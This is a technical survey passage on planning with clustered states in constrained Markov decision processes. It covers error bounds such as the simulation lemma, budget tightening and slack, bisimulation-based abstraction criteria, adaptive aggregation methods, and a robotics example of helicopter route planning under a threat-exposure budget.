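Since the planner can't rely on comparing optimal values, it needs a bound on the constraint error of each policy it might choose. The derivation below covers policies that use the same action probabilities in every ground state of a cluster. Each step costs between 0 and 1, so the total discounted cost lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$.

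Two numbers describe how much the clusters distort the ground problem. The largest difference between the cost of an action in a ground state and its average cost in the cluster is $e$. The corresponding number for transitions, $p$, uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. If one distribution gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.1. For every ground state and action, the planner compares the true probabilities of the next cluster with the averaged ones, and $p$ is the largest distance it finds:

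$$p=\max_{s,a}\ \frac12\sum_l\Big|\sum_{s'\in l}P(s'\mid s,a)-\bar P(l\mid k(s),a)\Big|.$$

Now fix a policy. Let $D$ be the largest difference, over all ground states, between the true total cost from that state and the cost that the reduced problem predicts from its cluster. Looking one step ahead, the difference has three parts:

- The immediate cost is off by at most $e$.
- The averaged transitions send up to $p$ of the probability to the wrong clusters. The predicted costs of two clusters differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so after discounting this adds at most $\gamma p/(1-\gamma)$.
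- Even where the next cluster is right, its predicted cost can be off by $D$, which adds at most $\gamma D$.

Hence $D\le e+\gamma p/(1-\gamma)+\gamma D$, and solving for $D$ gives

$$D\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[e+\frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $e=p=0.001$, the bracket is $0.001+0.099=0.1$ and the bound is 10. A policy with a predicted cost of 5 appears to meet a budget of 5, but its true cost could be 15, even though no one-step cost or probability is off by more than 0.001.

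Errors in the transitions contribute 9.9 of this, and errors in the per-step costs contribute 0.1. A wrong transition can put the system in a state where every later step has a high cost, whereas a wrong cost affects only one step. The bound is known as the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh in 2002. The survey also notes that the transition term grows with the square of the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$.

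Lobel and Parr found that the standard proof counts some errors more than once. It allows the model to misplace a fresh share $p$ of the probability at every step, even after it has already misplaced most of it. They tracked the overlap between the true and predicted distributions instead. At least a fraction $1-p$ of the overlap survives each step, so at least $(1-p)^t$ remains after $t$ steps. Adding up the costs on this basis gives

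$$D\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-e}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

They compared two models with the same states, but the argument carries over to clusters if the policy acts alike throughout each cluster.

| Discount factor, with $e=p=0.001$ | Highest possible total cost | Standard bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 | 9.1 |
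| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |

The improvement is large only when the standard bound is nearly useless. At $\gamma=0.99$ the bound falls from 10 to 9.1, still well above the budget of 5.

No one can lower this bound further without more assumptions, because Lobel and Parr constructed a pair of models that reaches it. A version with clusters has two ground states in one cluster and a trap that costs 1 at every step forever. One state costs nothing and leads only to itself. The other costs 0.001 per step and leads to the trap with probability 0.001; otherwise it stays where it is. If the planner puts all the cluster weight on the zero-cost state, the reduced problem predicts a total cost of 0, but a robot that starts in the other state has a true expected cost of 9.1.

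Most problems are milder than this, and the bound can be very pessimistic because $e$ and $p$ are the worst cases over all states and actions. In the warehouse zone of the first section, one cell out of 100 makes $e$ equal to 0.495. The survey describes a second version of the lemma that uses the model's average error on the data used to build it. This version needs an extra term for the difference between the evaluated policy and the policy that collected the data. That term matters for a constrained planner because a new policy may go straight to states that the old one seldom visited.

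### Planning with a tighter budget

If the constraint error is at most $\delta$ for every policy, any policy that meets a budget of $B-\delta$ in the reduced problem has a true cost of at most $B$. Tightening the budget reduces the reward by an amount that depends on the slack $\zeta$, which is how far the lowest-cost policy stays under the budget. Slater's condition is that $\zeta$ is positive.

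A mixture shows how the loss depends on the slack. Suppose for the moment that the planner knows the true costs and only wants to reduce them by $\delta$. The best feasible policy earns $R^*$ and costs at most $B$, and the cautious policy earns $R_0$ and costs $B-\zeta$. Before each run, the planner picks the cautious policy with probability $\delta/\zeta$ and otherwise the best one. The expected cost is then at most

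$$\Big(1-\frac{\delta}{\zeta}\Big)B+\frac{\delta}{\zeta}(B-\zeta)=B-\delta,$$

and the expected reward is

$$R^*-\frac{\delta}{\zeta}(R^*-R_0).$$

The best policy under the tighter budget earns at least as much as this mixture, so tightening the budget lowers the reward by at most a fraction $\delta/\zeta$ of the gap between the two rewards. If the budget is 5, the rewards are 80 and 50, and the cautious policy uses 1 unit of the budget, then the slack $\zeta$ is 4. A margin of $\delta=1$ therefore lowers the reward by at most a quarter of the gap, or 7.5.

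The planner can use a single policy instead of tossing a coin before each run. *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Zadorojniy and Shwartz, 2005) uses a theorem of Altman's which implies that any mixture of occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of a policy that depends only on the current state. To find this policy, the planner averages the expected visits of the two original policies and computes the action probabilities using the division from the first section. Averaging the action probabilities directly would generally give a different cost.

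In practice, the planner has only the predicted costs, so the truly best policy may appear to cost $B+\delta$, which the planner must reduce to $B-\delta$. The fraction becomes $2\delta/\zeta$, and the loss in the example could be 15. An error of up to $E$ in the predicted rewards adds another $2E$, as in the problem without a budget.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, analysed this remedy for a planner that has to estimate the transition probabilities from a simulator. Their algorithm draws the same number of samples for every state-action pair, builds a model from them and tightens the constraint. It then adjusts a Lagrange multiplier on the constraint and mixes the resulting policies, much as CARL does. Their bound on the lost reward also includes a term equal to twice the margin, and it holds only if the margin is less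 than half the slack.

The dependence on slack is also provably unavoidable. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, discount factor $\gamma$ and slack $\zeta$, an error of $\epsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$ in the constrained cost can make the best policy look infeasible, and the planner then loses $\epsilon$ in reward. At $\gamma=0.99$ and a slack of 4, the planner must know the cost to within 0.04 to keep the reward loss below 1.

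Strict compliance with the budget requires more samples. If the policy may exceed its budget by $\epsilon$, the algorithm needs on the order of $1/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$ samples per state and action, about as many as for a problem without constraints. If the policy may not exceed it at all, the algorithm needs on the order of $1/((1-\gamma)^5\zeta^2\epsilon^2)$, and no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. In the example, strict compliance takes about 625 times as many samples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

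Later work found the same dependence in other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) tightens the constraint for problems without discounting, and the number of samples grows with $1/\zeta^2$. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), where the learner must gather data by acting, allowing small violations again makes the problem as easy as one without constraints, while strict compliance adds a factor of $1/\zeta^2$.

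These results concern sampling error, which shrinks as the data grow. Aggregation error comes from real differences between the states in a cluster, so more data do not reduce it. To lower the bound on $\delta$ from 10 to 1 at $\gamma=0.99$, the planner would need clusters with $e=p=0.0001$, a tenth of the earlier values.

### When there is too little slack

The cautious policy costs $B-\zeta$, and no policy costs less. If $\delta$ is larger than $\zeta$, the tightened budget is below the lowest achievable cost, so mixing in more of the cautious policy can't meet it. With $B=5$ and $\delta=10$, the tightened budget would be −5, which no policy can meet when costs are never negative. The planner then finds no feasible policy, even though the original problem may have many.

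The planner can sometimes determine from the reduced problem whether the budget can be met. Let $m$ be the lowest predicted cost of any policy in that problem, which the planner can compute by minimising cost instead of maximising reward. If $m$ is at most $B-\delta$, the tightened problem has a solution that meets the budget in the original problem. If $m$ is above $B+\delta$, no policy that acts the same way in every state of a cluster can meet the budget. If $m$ is between these values, the planner can't determine from the reduced problem whether such a policy can meet the budget. In the example, this range includes every $m$ from 0 to 15.

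Feyzabadi and Carpin relax the budget when the reduced problem has no solution. This produces a plan, but the plan no longer has the guarantee that tightening the budget was supposed to provide.

With zero slack, any positive margin leaves no feasible policy, and even a planner without a margin can lose all its reward. Suppose a machine can work, for a reward of 1 per step, or stand idle, for no reward. Both actions have zero cost and the budget is 0, so the machine should always work, for a total reward of 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. If averaging raises the predicted cost of working to 0.0001 per step, only standing idle appears feasible, and the reward falls to 0. Any smaller positive error would cause the same loss. With a budget of 1, the error of 0.0001 would have no effect, because the predicted total cost of always working would be only 0.01.

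*Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes* (Avrachenkov, Filar and colleagues, 2016) describes when such jumps can occur in a linear program whose coefficients all change slightly. If the feasible solutions stay bounded, no equation is redundant, and some feasible solution has only positive variables, then the solutions of the changed programs approach solutions of the original as the change shrinks. Without such a positive solution, the solutions may jump. In the machine example, the variable for unspent budget is zero in every feasible solution, so the positivity condition fails. This condition is stricter than requiring positive slack, since it also fails if the system can never reach some state.

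Some kinds of approximation do not require slack. In *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, Altman computed the optimal value through finite-state approximations without the Slater-type condition that most earlier methods had needed.

### What happens when costs, transitions or budgets change

Clustering changes a problem's costs and transition probabilities, so results on how sensitive CMDPs are to such changes are directly relevant. In *Sensitivity of constrained Markov decision processes*, Altman and Shwartz (1991) studied problems with finitely many states and actions and discounted, average or finite-horizon costs. They reduced several of these problems to one generic linear program and used it to examine small changes in the transition matrix and the per-step costs. They also gave conditions under which the optimal value changes continuously with the discount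 factor, so that the solution for average costs is the limit of the discounted solutions as $\gamma$ approaches 1. They were interested in adaptive policies, which act on estimates of an unknown system, so they needed to know that good estimates lead to nearly optimal behaviour.

Altman and Gaitsgory (1993), in *Stability and singular perturbations in constrained Markov decision problems*, established conditions under which both the optimal value and the optimal policy are stable when costs, transitions or the discount factor change. For average costs, they assumed that the system has a single ergodic chain, a group of states among which it keeps moving in the long run, but for discounted costs they allowed several such groups. They also studied singular problems, in which the value and the policy jump. Altman, Tidball and colleagues (2000) later extended the analysis of the move from discounted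 to average costs to cover systems with several groups.

Continuity means that the effect of an error vanishes as the error does, but it doesn't give a planner the margin for a particular set of clusters. Calculating that margin still requires a numerical bound such as the one above.

Zadorojniy and Shwartz studied changes in the budget while keeping the costs and transitions fixed. They assumed finitely many states and actions, discounted costs, and a fixed starting distribution. They call a policy robust if, after a small change in the budget, a small change in the policy is enough to make it optimal again.

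Their main theorem is that changing an optimal policy's action probabilities, without adding a new action in any state, gives a policy that is optimal for budgets equal to its own costs. The proof uses the linear program's dual variables, which certify that a policy is optimal as long as it never takes the actions they rule out. Changing the probabilities of the remaining actions doesn't affect this.

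With a single budget, the best policy needs to randomise in at most one state, so changing one probability gives the best policy for a range of budgets, as with the warehouse robot. A planner that tightens its budget within this range can adjust that probability instead of solving the linear program again. Outside the range, the best policy may need new actions and can be quite different. Iyer and Hemachandra (2010), in *Sensitivity analysis and optimal ultimately stationary deterministic policies*, used this kind of analysis to improve an algorithm by Feinberg and Shwartz for finding policies that eventually stop randomising.

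### What happens when the start changes

In *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Tercan and Ozay (2025) quantify the effect of changing the starting distribution. They assume a finite, discounted problem with known, fixed costs, transitions and budgets, and leave changes in the transitions to future work.

For a fixed policy, checking the budget is easy. The expected cost is the average of the costs from each starting state, weighted by the starting probabilities, so a planner that has stored those costs can check any new start with one sum. It is harder to know how much reward the best policy for the new start would earn. Tercan and Ozay bound this with the prices from the old solution. With one budget, their bound on the best reward from a new starting distribution $q'$ is

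$$J^*(q')\le\sum_s q'(s)\,W(s)+\lambda B,$$

where $\lambda$ is the old price of a unit of cost and $W(s)$ is the highest total of reward minus $\lambda$ times cost that any policy can collect from state $s$. The bound holds because a feasible policy costs at most $B$. Its reward is therefore no more than its priced total plus $\lambda B$, and its priced total is no more than the average of $W$.

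In the left-right example, the solution for $\beta=0.6$ has a Lagrange multiplier of 1, with $W=0$ on the left and $W=2$ on the right. For $\beta=0.8$, these values give a bound of $0.2\times2=0.4$, which equals the best reward. For $\beta=0.4$, they give a bound of 1.2, which is above the best reward of 1 because the budget no longer limits the agent and the old multiplier is too high.

Tercan and Ozay also derived a bound from the general theory of changes in linear programs, and another from the fact that the best reward is a concave function of the starting distribution. The concavity bound requires solving the CMDP once for every possible starting state and once more for a uniform start. They tested all three bounds on 100 random problems with 100 states, three actions and two constraints, using the uniform distribution as the old start. The table gives the median gap between each bound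 and the true best reward, as a percentage of that reward.

| Total variation distance from the old start | Price-based bound | Linear-program change | Concavity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25–0.5 | 0.014% | 2.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.5–0.75 | 0.048% | 3.7% | 18.7% |
| 0.75–1 | 0.297% | 9.1% | 61.2% |

The price-based bound is the tightest and requires solving only one problem, but unlike the other two, it gives no lower limit on the best reward.

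A second experiment shows how a policy can exceed its limits when only the starting distribution changes. A motor must balance a pendulum upright above a water surface, with limits on expected energy use and on the time the pendulum spends under water. Tercan and Ozay computed the best policy for starts near the top, for starts near the bottom, and for uniformly distributed starts. They then drew 100 random starting distributions and counted how often each policy met both limits and came within 0.01 of the best reward.

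The policy for the uniform start succeeded in 51 cases, the one for the top in 33 and the one for the bottom in 1. The policy for the top usually failed by using too much energy. A pendulum that starts upright needs little torque, so the policy can waste energy in other positions without raising the average much. From most other starts, the pendulum is often in those positions, and the waste pushes energy use over the budget. The policy for the bottom stayed within the budget from more starts, but it often used too little torque to come close enough to the best reward.

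The exact counts took about 16 minutes, because each new start required solving the CMDP again. The bound based on dual variables took 0.03 seconds to compute and confirmed 51, 26 and 1 of the cases.

The pendulum model is itself an aggregation. Tercan and Ozay divided angle and speed into 50 intervals each, which gives 2,500 clusters, and estimated the transitions by simulating from 100 uniformly random points in each cluster. They calculated all costs in this reduced model, so the counts exclude any constraint error caused by replacing the continuous pendulum with clusters.

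## Which states can share a cluster, answers since 1997

The pendulum model groups states with similar angles and speeds, but neighbouring states on a grid can have very different futures. Since the 1990s, researchers have therefore tried to define similarity by what happens after the agent acts. Most of these definitions use only a single reward, so a cluster can be exactly right for the reward and still give the wrong cost.

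### Matching rewards and transitions

Dean and Givan brought the strictest definition into planning in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (1997). They adapted bisimulation, which computer scientists use to decide whether two systems behave alike. Two states $s$ and $t$ can share a cluster if every action $a$ has the same reward in both and the same total probability of leading to each cluster $l$:

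$$r(s,a)=r(t,a),\qquad \sum_{s'\in l}P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{s'\in l}P(s'\mid t,a).$$

A planner can find the largest such clusters by repeated splitting. It first groups states with equal rewards. Whenever states in a cluster differ in their probability of reaching some other cluster, it splits that cluster. Each split can reveal new differences elsewhere, so the planner continues until no cluster needs splitting.

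Suppose ten identical corridors have five cells each, and a robot earns 1 for leaving the last cell. The last cells separate from the rest first because their reward differs, then the cells before them, and so on. The 50 cells end up in five clusters, one for each distance from the exit. The averages in the reduced problem are then exact, so it predicts the reward of any cluster-level policy without error.

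*Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a related definition, the MDP homomorphism, which also lets the planner rename actions in each state. Bisimulation separates the two rooms with reversed buttons described in the section on lost value, but a homomorphism can merge them because "press the button that gives the reward" has the same result in both.

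Under exact matching, two states can't share a cluster if a move succeeds with probability 0.9 in one and 0.901 in the other. Approximate bisimulation therefore allows rewards and transition probabilities to differ by up to a tolerance. But with a tolerance of 0.1, a state with a reward of 1.1 matches states with rewards of 1.0 and 1.2, which don't match each other. The clusters then depend on the order in which the planner forms them. Fixed bins remove this dependence on order, although they can separate two nearly identical states on either side of a boundary.

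### Measuring how far apart two states are

Ferns, Panangaden and Precup replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2004). Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, use this version of it:

$$d(s,t)=\max_a\Big\{|r(s,a)-r(t,a)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),P(\cdot\mid t,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

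The term $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution of next states into the other, where the distance from state $u$ to state $v$ is $d(u,v)$. Two states are therefore close if their rewards are similar and they lead to states that are close. Since $d$ appears on both sides of the formula, the planner starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula repeatedly.

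Ferns and colleagues proved that the optimal values of two states differ by at most their distance. For example, if two states have rewards of 0.5 and 0.4, each leads only to itself, and $\gamma=0.95$, their distance is $0.1/0.05=2$, which is also the difference between their values. The 1996 bound on the value error was hard to use partly because it depends on how much the optimal values vary within a cluster, and those values are unknown. The planner can use the largest distance within the cluster instead.

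Computing the distances takes a lot of work, however. Tao and colleagues show that the remaining error after $n$ rounds is at most $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest difference in reward. If that difference is 1 and $\gamma=0.95$, the bound falls below 0.01 after 149 rounds. Each round requires solving a small optimisation problem for every action and every pair of states, and 10,000 states make about 50 million pairs. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, asks that an abstraction preserve near-optimal behaviour, be efficient to construct, and reduce planning or learning time. The distance helps with the first requirement, but computing it can easily take too long to meet the other two.

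The distance between two states can also be much larger than the difference between their optimal values. In the button example, if the robot always stays in the same room, the rooms have equal optimal values, but the distance between them is 20, the largest possible.

Tao and colleagues extended the distance to states in two different problems, so that a planner can compare each ground state directly with its counterpart in the reduced problem. They assume that every state in a cluster takes on the rewards and transitions of one representative. If no state is further than $\sigma$ from its representative, the value error is at most

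$$\frac{\sigma}{1-\gamma},$$

which is half of an earlier bound. With $\gamma=0.95$ and $\sigma=0.5$, it falls from 20 to 10. They tested the bound on random problems with 20 states and five actions, in which half the states took on the figures of a representative. In 100 trials at each of nine discount factors, it was much closer to the true error than the older one. The paper considers a single reward and no budgets.

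### From the whole model to the best action

Finding a good policy may not require preserving the whole model. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) orders five criteria for clustering states from strictest to loosest. Clusters that meet one criterion also meet all the looser ones. Three of the five use the optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$, the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards.

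| What states in a cluster have in common | Is the reduced problem's best policy also best in the ground problem? |
|---|---|
| Rewards and transition probabilities into every cluster | Yes |
| Value of every action, under every policy that acts alike within clusters | Yes |
| Optimal value $Q^*$ of every action | Yes |
| A best action and its optimal value | Yes |
| A best action | Not always |

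The loosest criterion, which merges states that share a best action, can fail because those states may have very different values. Suppose an agent can move to state A with a penalty of 1 or to state B with no penalty. The same action is best in both states, but it earns 10 in A and 0 in B. If the planner merges A and B with equal weights, it values both at 5. The agent then moves to B to avoid the penalty and earns 0 instead of 9.

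Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman studied approximate versions in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2016), and Abel's thesis has a chapter on them. They considered clusters with similar optimal action values, clusters with similar models, and two types based on probability distributions over actions. If the optimal value of each action differs by at most $\varepsilon$ within a cluster, the policy from the reduced problem loses at most

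$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The reasoning is much like that behind the 1996 bound on the greedy policy's loss, and the resulting bound is no tighter. The predicted action values are off by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so a wrong choice can lose up to twice that at every step. But this bound applies to policies that use the same action throughout a cluster, which is safe because every action, not just the best one, has similar values across the cluster.

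For clusters with similar rewards and transitions, Abel and colleagues' bound has another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and grows with the number of ground states. The tolerance applies separately to the probability of reaching each cluster, so many small errors can add up.

### Equal rewards, unequal costs

All five criteria can fail when there is a budget. Suppose a robot can leave a depot through a north gate or a south gate. Both gates have the same reward and lead to the same yard, but the south gate uses one unit of the budget and the north gate uses none. The gates satisfy exact bisimulation for the reward, so they meet every criterion in the table, and their bisimulation distance is zero.

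If the planner merges them with equal weights, it predicts the reward exactly but predicts a cost of 0.5 for each gate. With a budget of 0.5 per trip, both routes appear feasible and equally good, so the planner may choose the south gate, whose true cost is twice the budget. With a budget of 0.4, neither route appears feasible, although the north gate's true cost is zero.

Requiring the costs to match as well would separate the gates. If all states in a cluster have the same reward, the same costs and the same transition probabilities into every cluster, the reduced problem also preserves the best constrained policy. That policy's expected visits to each ground state, added up within each cluster, satisfy the conservation rule of the reduced linear program and give the same reward and costs. The reduced problem therefore has a solution at least as good as the best ground policy. Conversely,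 any policy from the reduced problem has exactly its predicted reward and costs in the ground problem.

The second criterion also carries over to constrained planning if the costs meet it too, because it covers every policy that acts the same way in every state of a cluster. The three looser criteria are less useful because they depend on the best actions without a budget. In the warehouse example, the best policy without a budget always takes the short route, but the budget requires the detour four times out of five. A criterion based on the short route alone could merge states whose detours differ in length.

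Requiring states in a cluster to match on costs as well as reward can greatly increase the number of clusters. Suppose the reward and costs depend only on the state, and the planner divides each into ten bins. The reward alone gives up to 10 groups, while the reward and three costs give up to $10^4=10{,}000$. If they also depend on which of four actions the agent takes, there are 16 quantities to match and up to $10^{16}$ combinations. Many combinations may contain no states, and there can't be more groups than ground states, but differences in transitions can split the groups further.

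Ten bins may also be too coarse. If a cost ranges from 0 to 1 per step, costs within a bin can differ by 0.1. At $\gamma=0.99$, this difference can total 10 over all discounted steps, which is too large an error when the budget is 5. To limit the error to 0.5, the planner would need bins of width 0.005, or 200 bins per cost. With ten bins for the reward and 200 for each of three costs, there could be up to $10\times200^3=80$ million groups, even before accounting for transitions.

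The planner could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each unit of cost and match states only on the result. With a penalty of 1, however, a state with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1 gets the same result as a state with a reward of 1 and no cost. Merging them would again hide a difference in cost, and the right penalty isn't known in advance.

### Regrouping as value estimates improve

Adaptive methods group states by their current estimated values and regroup them as the estimates improve. This avoids computing distances between all pairs of states.

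*An Adaptive State Aggregation Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Gaebler and colleagues, 2021) presents a planner that alternates between two phases. In the first, it updates the value of every ground state. In the second, it divides the range of values into intervals of width $\varepsilon$, groups the states in each interval into one cluster, and updates only the cluster values for a while. If the values range from 0 to 20 and $\varepsilon=0.5$, there are at most about 40 clusters, however many ground states there are.

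The method's error eventually stays within $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, twice the bound for clusters formed from the true optimal values. This guarantee requires a limit on the length of each cluster phase, because errors can accumulate during the phase. On mazes with 250,000 positions, the method converged faster than ordinary value iteration, which updates every state in every round. The method handles only a single objective and does not support budget constraints.

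Chen and colleagues form new clusters after every full update, whereas Forghieri, Castel and colleagues, in *Progressive State Space Disaggregation for Infinite Horizon Dynamic Programming*, presented at the planning conference ICAPS in 2024, keep the old clusters and only split them. Their planner starts with a single cluster and repeats two steps:

- It updates the cluster values until another update would change them by at most $\varepsilon$.
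- It does one exact update for every ground state, and cuts any cluster whose results differ by more than $\varepsilon$ into slices of width $\varepsilon$.

Every round of splitting adds at least one cluster, so the method stops after at most about as many rounds as there are ground states. The final value error is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and optimal values within a cluster differ by at most twice that. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and rewards between 0 and 1, values range from 0 to 100 and the error is at most 2.

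Forghieri and colleagues added this process to value iteration and to modified policy iteration, which alternates between estimating a policy's value and improving the policy. The table gives average solving times in seconds over ten runs. Each percentage is the share of possible transitions that have a nonzero probability.

| Problem | Value iteration | With splitting | Modified policy iteration | With splitting | Bertsekas and Castanon |
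|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500 states, 1% | 113.3 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Random, 500 states, 65% | 1,915.4 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Two queues, 12,544 states | 41.5 | 18.8 | 4,211 | 995 | 3,577 |
| Four Rooms grid, 324 states | 10.3 | 14.2 | 47 | 10 | 47 |

Splitting made value iteration almost 300 times faster on the denser random problems, where optimal values vary so little between states that a few clusters are enough. It made value iteration slower on the Four Rooms grid, where states differ mainly in their distance from the exit. Value information spreads from the exit one step at a time, which causes many rounds of splitting. In the worst case, each round separates only one state, and the total work can exceed that of ordinary value iteration by a factor equal to the number of states. The planner also has to visit every ground state whenever it checks for splits.

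The method has no cost budget, and its final clusters in Four Rooms show why adding one would be difficult. Each cluster contains cells at the same distance from the exit. One cell might be beside a staircase and another in an empty room, but if a fall affects only a constrained cost, the planner will never put them in separate clusters.

Guan and colleagues use action values instead, since states with the same value may need different actions. Their 2026 method divides a square map into quarters, then repeatedly divides some of those into smaller quarters. It learns action values for each cluster and for the quarters it would split into. The designer sets a penalty $\lambda$ for each additional cluster, and a split adds three. The planner splits a cluster if the best action value in one of its quarters exceeds the cluster's own best action value by at least $3(1-\gamma)\lambda$. It merges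 the four quarters again if this difference falls below the threshold.

In one maze with 256 cells, the method used 34 clusters at $\lambda=10$ and 55 at $\lambda=5$. With the higher penalty, $\lambda=10$, it left out two narrow corridors and produced a longer route. On a maze with 1,024 cells, it used 232 clusters. After the goal moved, learning was faster with the old clusters than from scratch.

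The number of clusters could fall only so far. In a separate navigation test, policies with fewer than a fifth as many clusters as ground states succeeded less than 60% of the time. Guan and colleagues account for reward and the number of clusters, but not for constrained costs. If a collision risk did not affect the reward, their planner would not split a cluster because of it.

### Preserving values without matching every state

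Zhao and colleagues use a condition on weighted averages instead of individual states. Each abstract state is a probability distribution over ground states, and these distributions can overlap. Every transition distribution in the ground problem must be a linear combination of these distributions. The value of each abstract state then exactly equals the weighted average of the ground values for any ground policy.

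Suppose a problem has only three different transition distributions, and the third is the average of the other two. Two abstract states are enough under this condition, whereas a homomorphism needs at least three. The reduction depends on how many of the distributions are linearly independent. The Four Rooms problem has as many independent distributions as ground states, so the exact method does not reduce the number of states.

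On problems with 100 ground states, the exact method reached the best policy when it had enough abstract states. With only 80%, 50% or 20% of that number, it often oscillated and did not always reach the best policy. Zhao and colleagues therefore developed a second algorithm for smaller models. For a ground policy $\pi$, let $J(\pi)$ be its true reward and $\hat J(\pi)$ its predicted reward. They prove that

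$$J(\pi)\ge \hat J(\pi)-\frac{g(\pi)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $g(\pi)$ measures how much the abstract model distorts the next-step values. The algorithm adjusts both the policy and the abstract states to raise the right-hand side, so it gives up some predicted reward for a smaller possible error.

They tested the algorithm on problems with 3,600 to 6,400 states, using half as many abstract states as exactness requires. It earned more reward in the same computing time than seven other algorithms, including those of Forghieri and Chen, on every problem except Four Rooms, where it performed about as well. They attribute much of the speed to using matrix operations instead of nested loops, so some of the advantage may come from the implementation.

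Zhao and colleagues include only one reward, but their exact condition could extend to costs more easily than the reward-based criteria could. The condition concerns only transitions, so the same averaging that gives a policy's exact reward would also give its exact cost. It would put the north and south gates in separate clusters, because the robot can choose to go to either one.

However, one step of their argument would have to change, because it says the starting distribution doesn't affect the best policy, and this is no longer true when there is a budget. The abstract states would therefore have to reproduce the actual starting distribution as well. Their second algorithm would also need a bound on cost, since its current bound only limits how far the true reward can fall below the predicted reward.

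### Estimating the error from data

All these methods need the transition probabilities or a way to learn about them by acting. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) estimates its generalised distance from recorded steps. It keeps only states with enough samples, estimates their rewards and transitions, and computes the distances from those estimates. It also changes the distance to compare each action with the most similar action in the other state. The rooms with reversed buttons are then at distance zero, but merging them is safe only if the policy translates between the buttons.

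For 20 states, rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, no distance can exceed 10, yet by the paper's formula, estimating the distances to within 1 with 95% confidence takes about 6 million samples for every state and action. The 95% confidence applies to each transition probability separately, and covering all 2,000 at once would take about three times as many samples. The number of samples grows with the square of the number of states, so using ten representative states instead of 20 would reduce it to a quarter.

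The estimate can be useful with less data than the formula requires. Tao and colleagues recorded data from a wireless network that served a camera, a gaming laptop and a smartphone, and built hundreds of simulators from it. They calculated each simulator's distance from the real network, trained a policy in it, and ran the policy on the real network. The loss in throughput increased roughly in line with the distance, so one could use the distance to choose good simulators before training. They optimized only throughput, with no budget for energy or delay.

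The paper also gives a version of the distance for a fixed policy, which bounds the error in that policy's predicted reward. The same calculation with a cost in place of the reward would bound the policy's constraint error, but Tao and colleagues do not apply it to budgets.

Estimating an average error takes much less data than estimating the worst error over all states. If each sampled step has an error between 0 and 1, about 18,400 independent samples are enough to estimate the average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of states. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez use this approach in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction of Markov Decision Processes* (2022). They train a neural network to group states, and they estimate the average errors in rewards and transitions while the agent follows a given policy.

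However, the average error can be small despite a rare but serious error in a constrained cost. Suppose a cluster model omits a cost of 0.5 in a state that the data-collecting policy visits once in 1,000 steps. This adds only 0.0005 to the average error, far below the precision of 0.01. But if a new policy visits that state once per trip, the true cost of each trip is 0.5 higher than the model predicts.

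## Clustered planning for robots with a budget, 2013 to 2017

The first planners to combine clusters with a budget came from robotics, where a plan has to limit danger as well as travel.

### A helicopter over Chicago

Ding, Pinto and Surana described a two-level planner in *Strategic planning under uncertainties via constrained Markov decision processes* (2013). The upper level solves a CMDP over an abstract map, and a path planner below it plans the movements. *Hierarchical Multi-objective Planning*, by Ding, Englot, Pinto and colleagues (2014), added a way to replan when conditions change. They tested it on a simulated helicopter flying over a 10 km by 10 km section of Chicago.

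Some buildings contain threats, and the helicopter's exposure grows with the time it spends near them. The helicopter must reach a goal using as little fuel as possible, with a probability of at least 0.65 of arriving before a threat disables it.

The upper level divides the map into cells. A state records whether the helicopter still works and which obstacle-free boundary between cells it has reached, and each action takes it across one cell to another boundary. Before the mission, the path planner attempts every crossing many times, and the share of attempts that find a path gives the probability that the crossing succeeds. The upper level uses the average length of the safest path as the predicted distance and the average exposure on the shortest path as the predicted exposure. Both predictions are cautious because no sensible path is longer than the safest one or more exposed than the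 shortest one.

During the flight, the path planner looks for the shortest path that keeps exposure within the amount predicted for that crossing. If no such path exists, perhaps because a new threat has appeared, the upper level receives the new exposure figure, checks whether the mission can still reach the required probability, and replans if it can't. When Ding and colleagues added threats at random during a simulated mission, the system had to replan several times.

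The limit on each crossing keeps the actual exposure from exceeding the prediction. However, Ding and colleagues show only sample flights, so we don't know how often the helicopter would arrive safely over many missions. They also have no detailed CMDP of the whole city to compare with.

### Fixed rectangles on a factory floor

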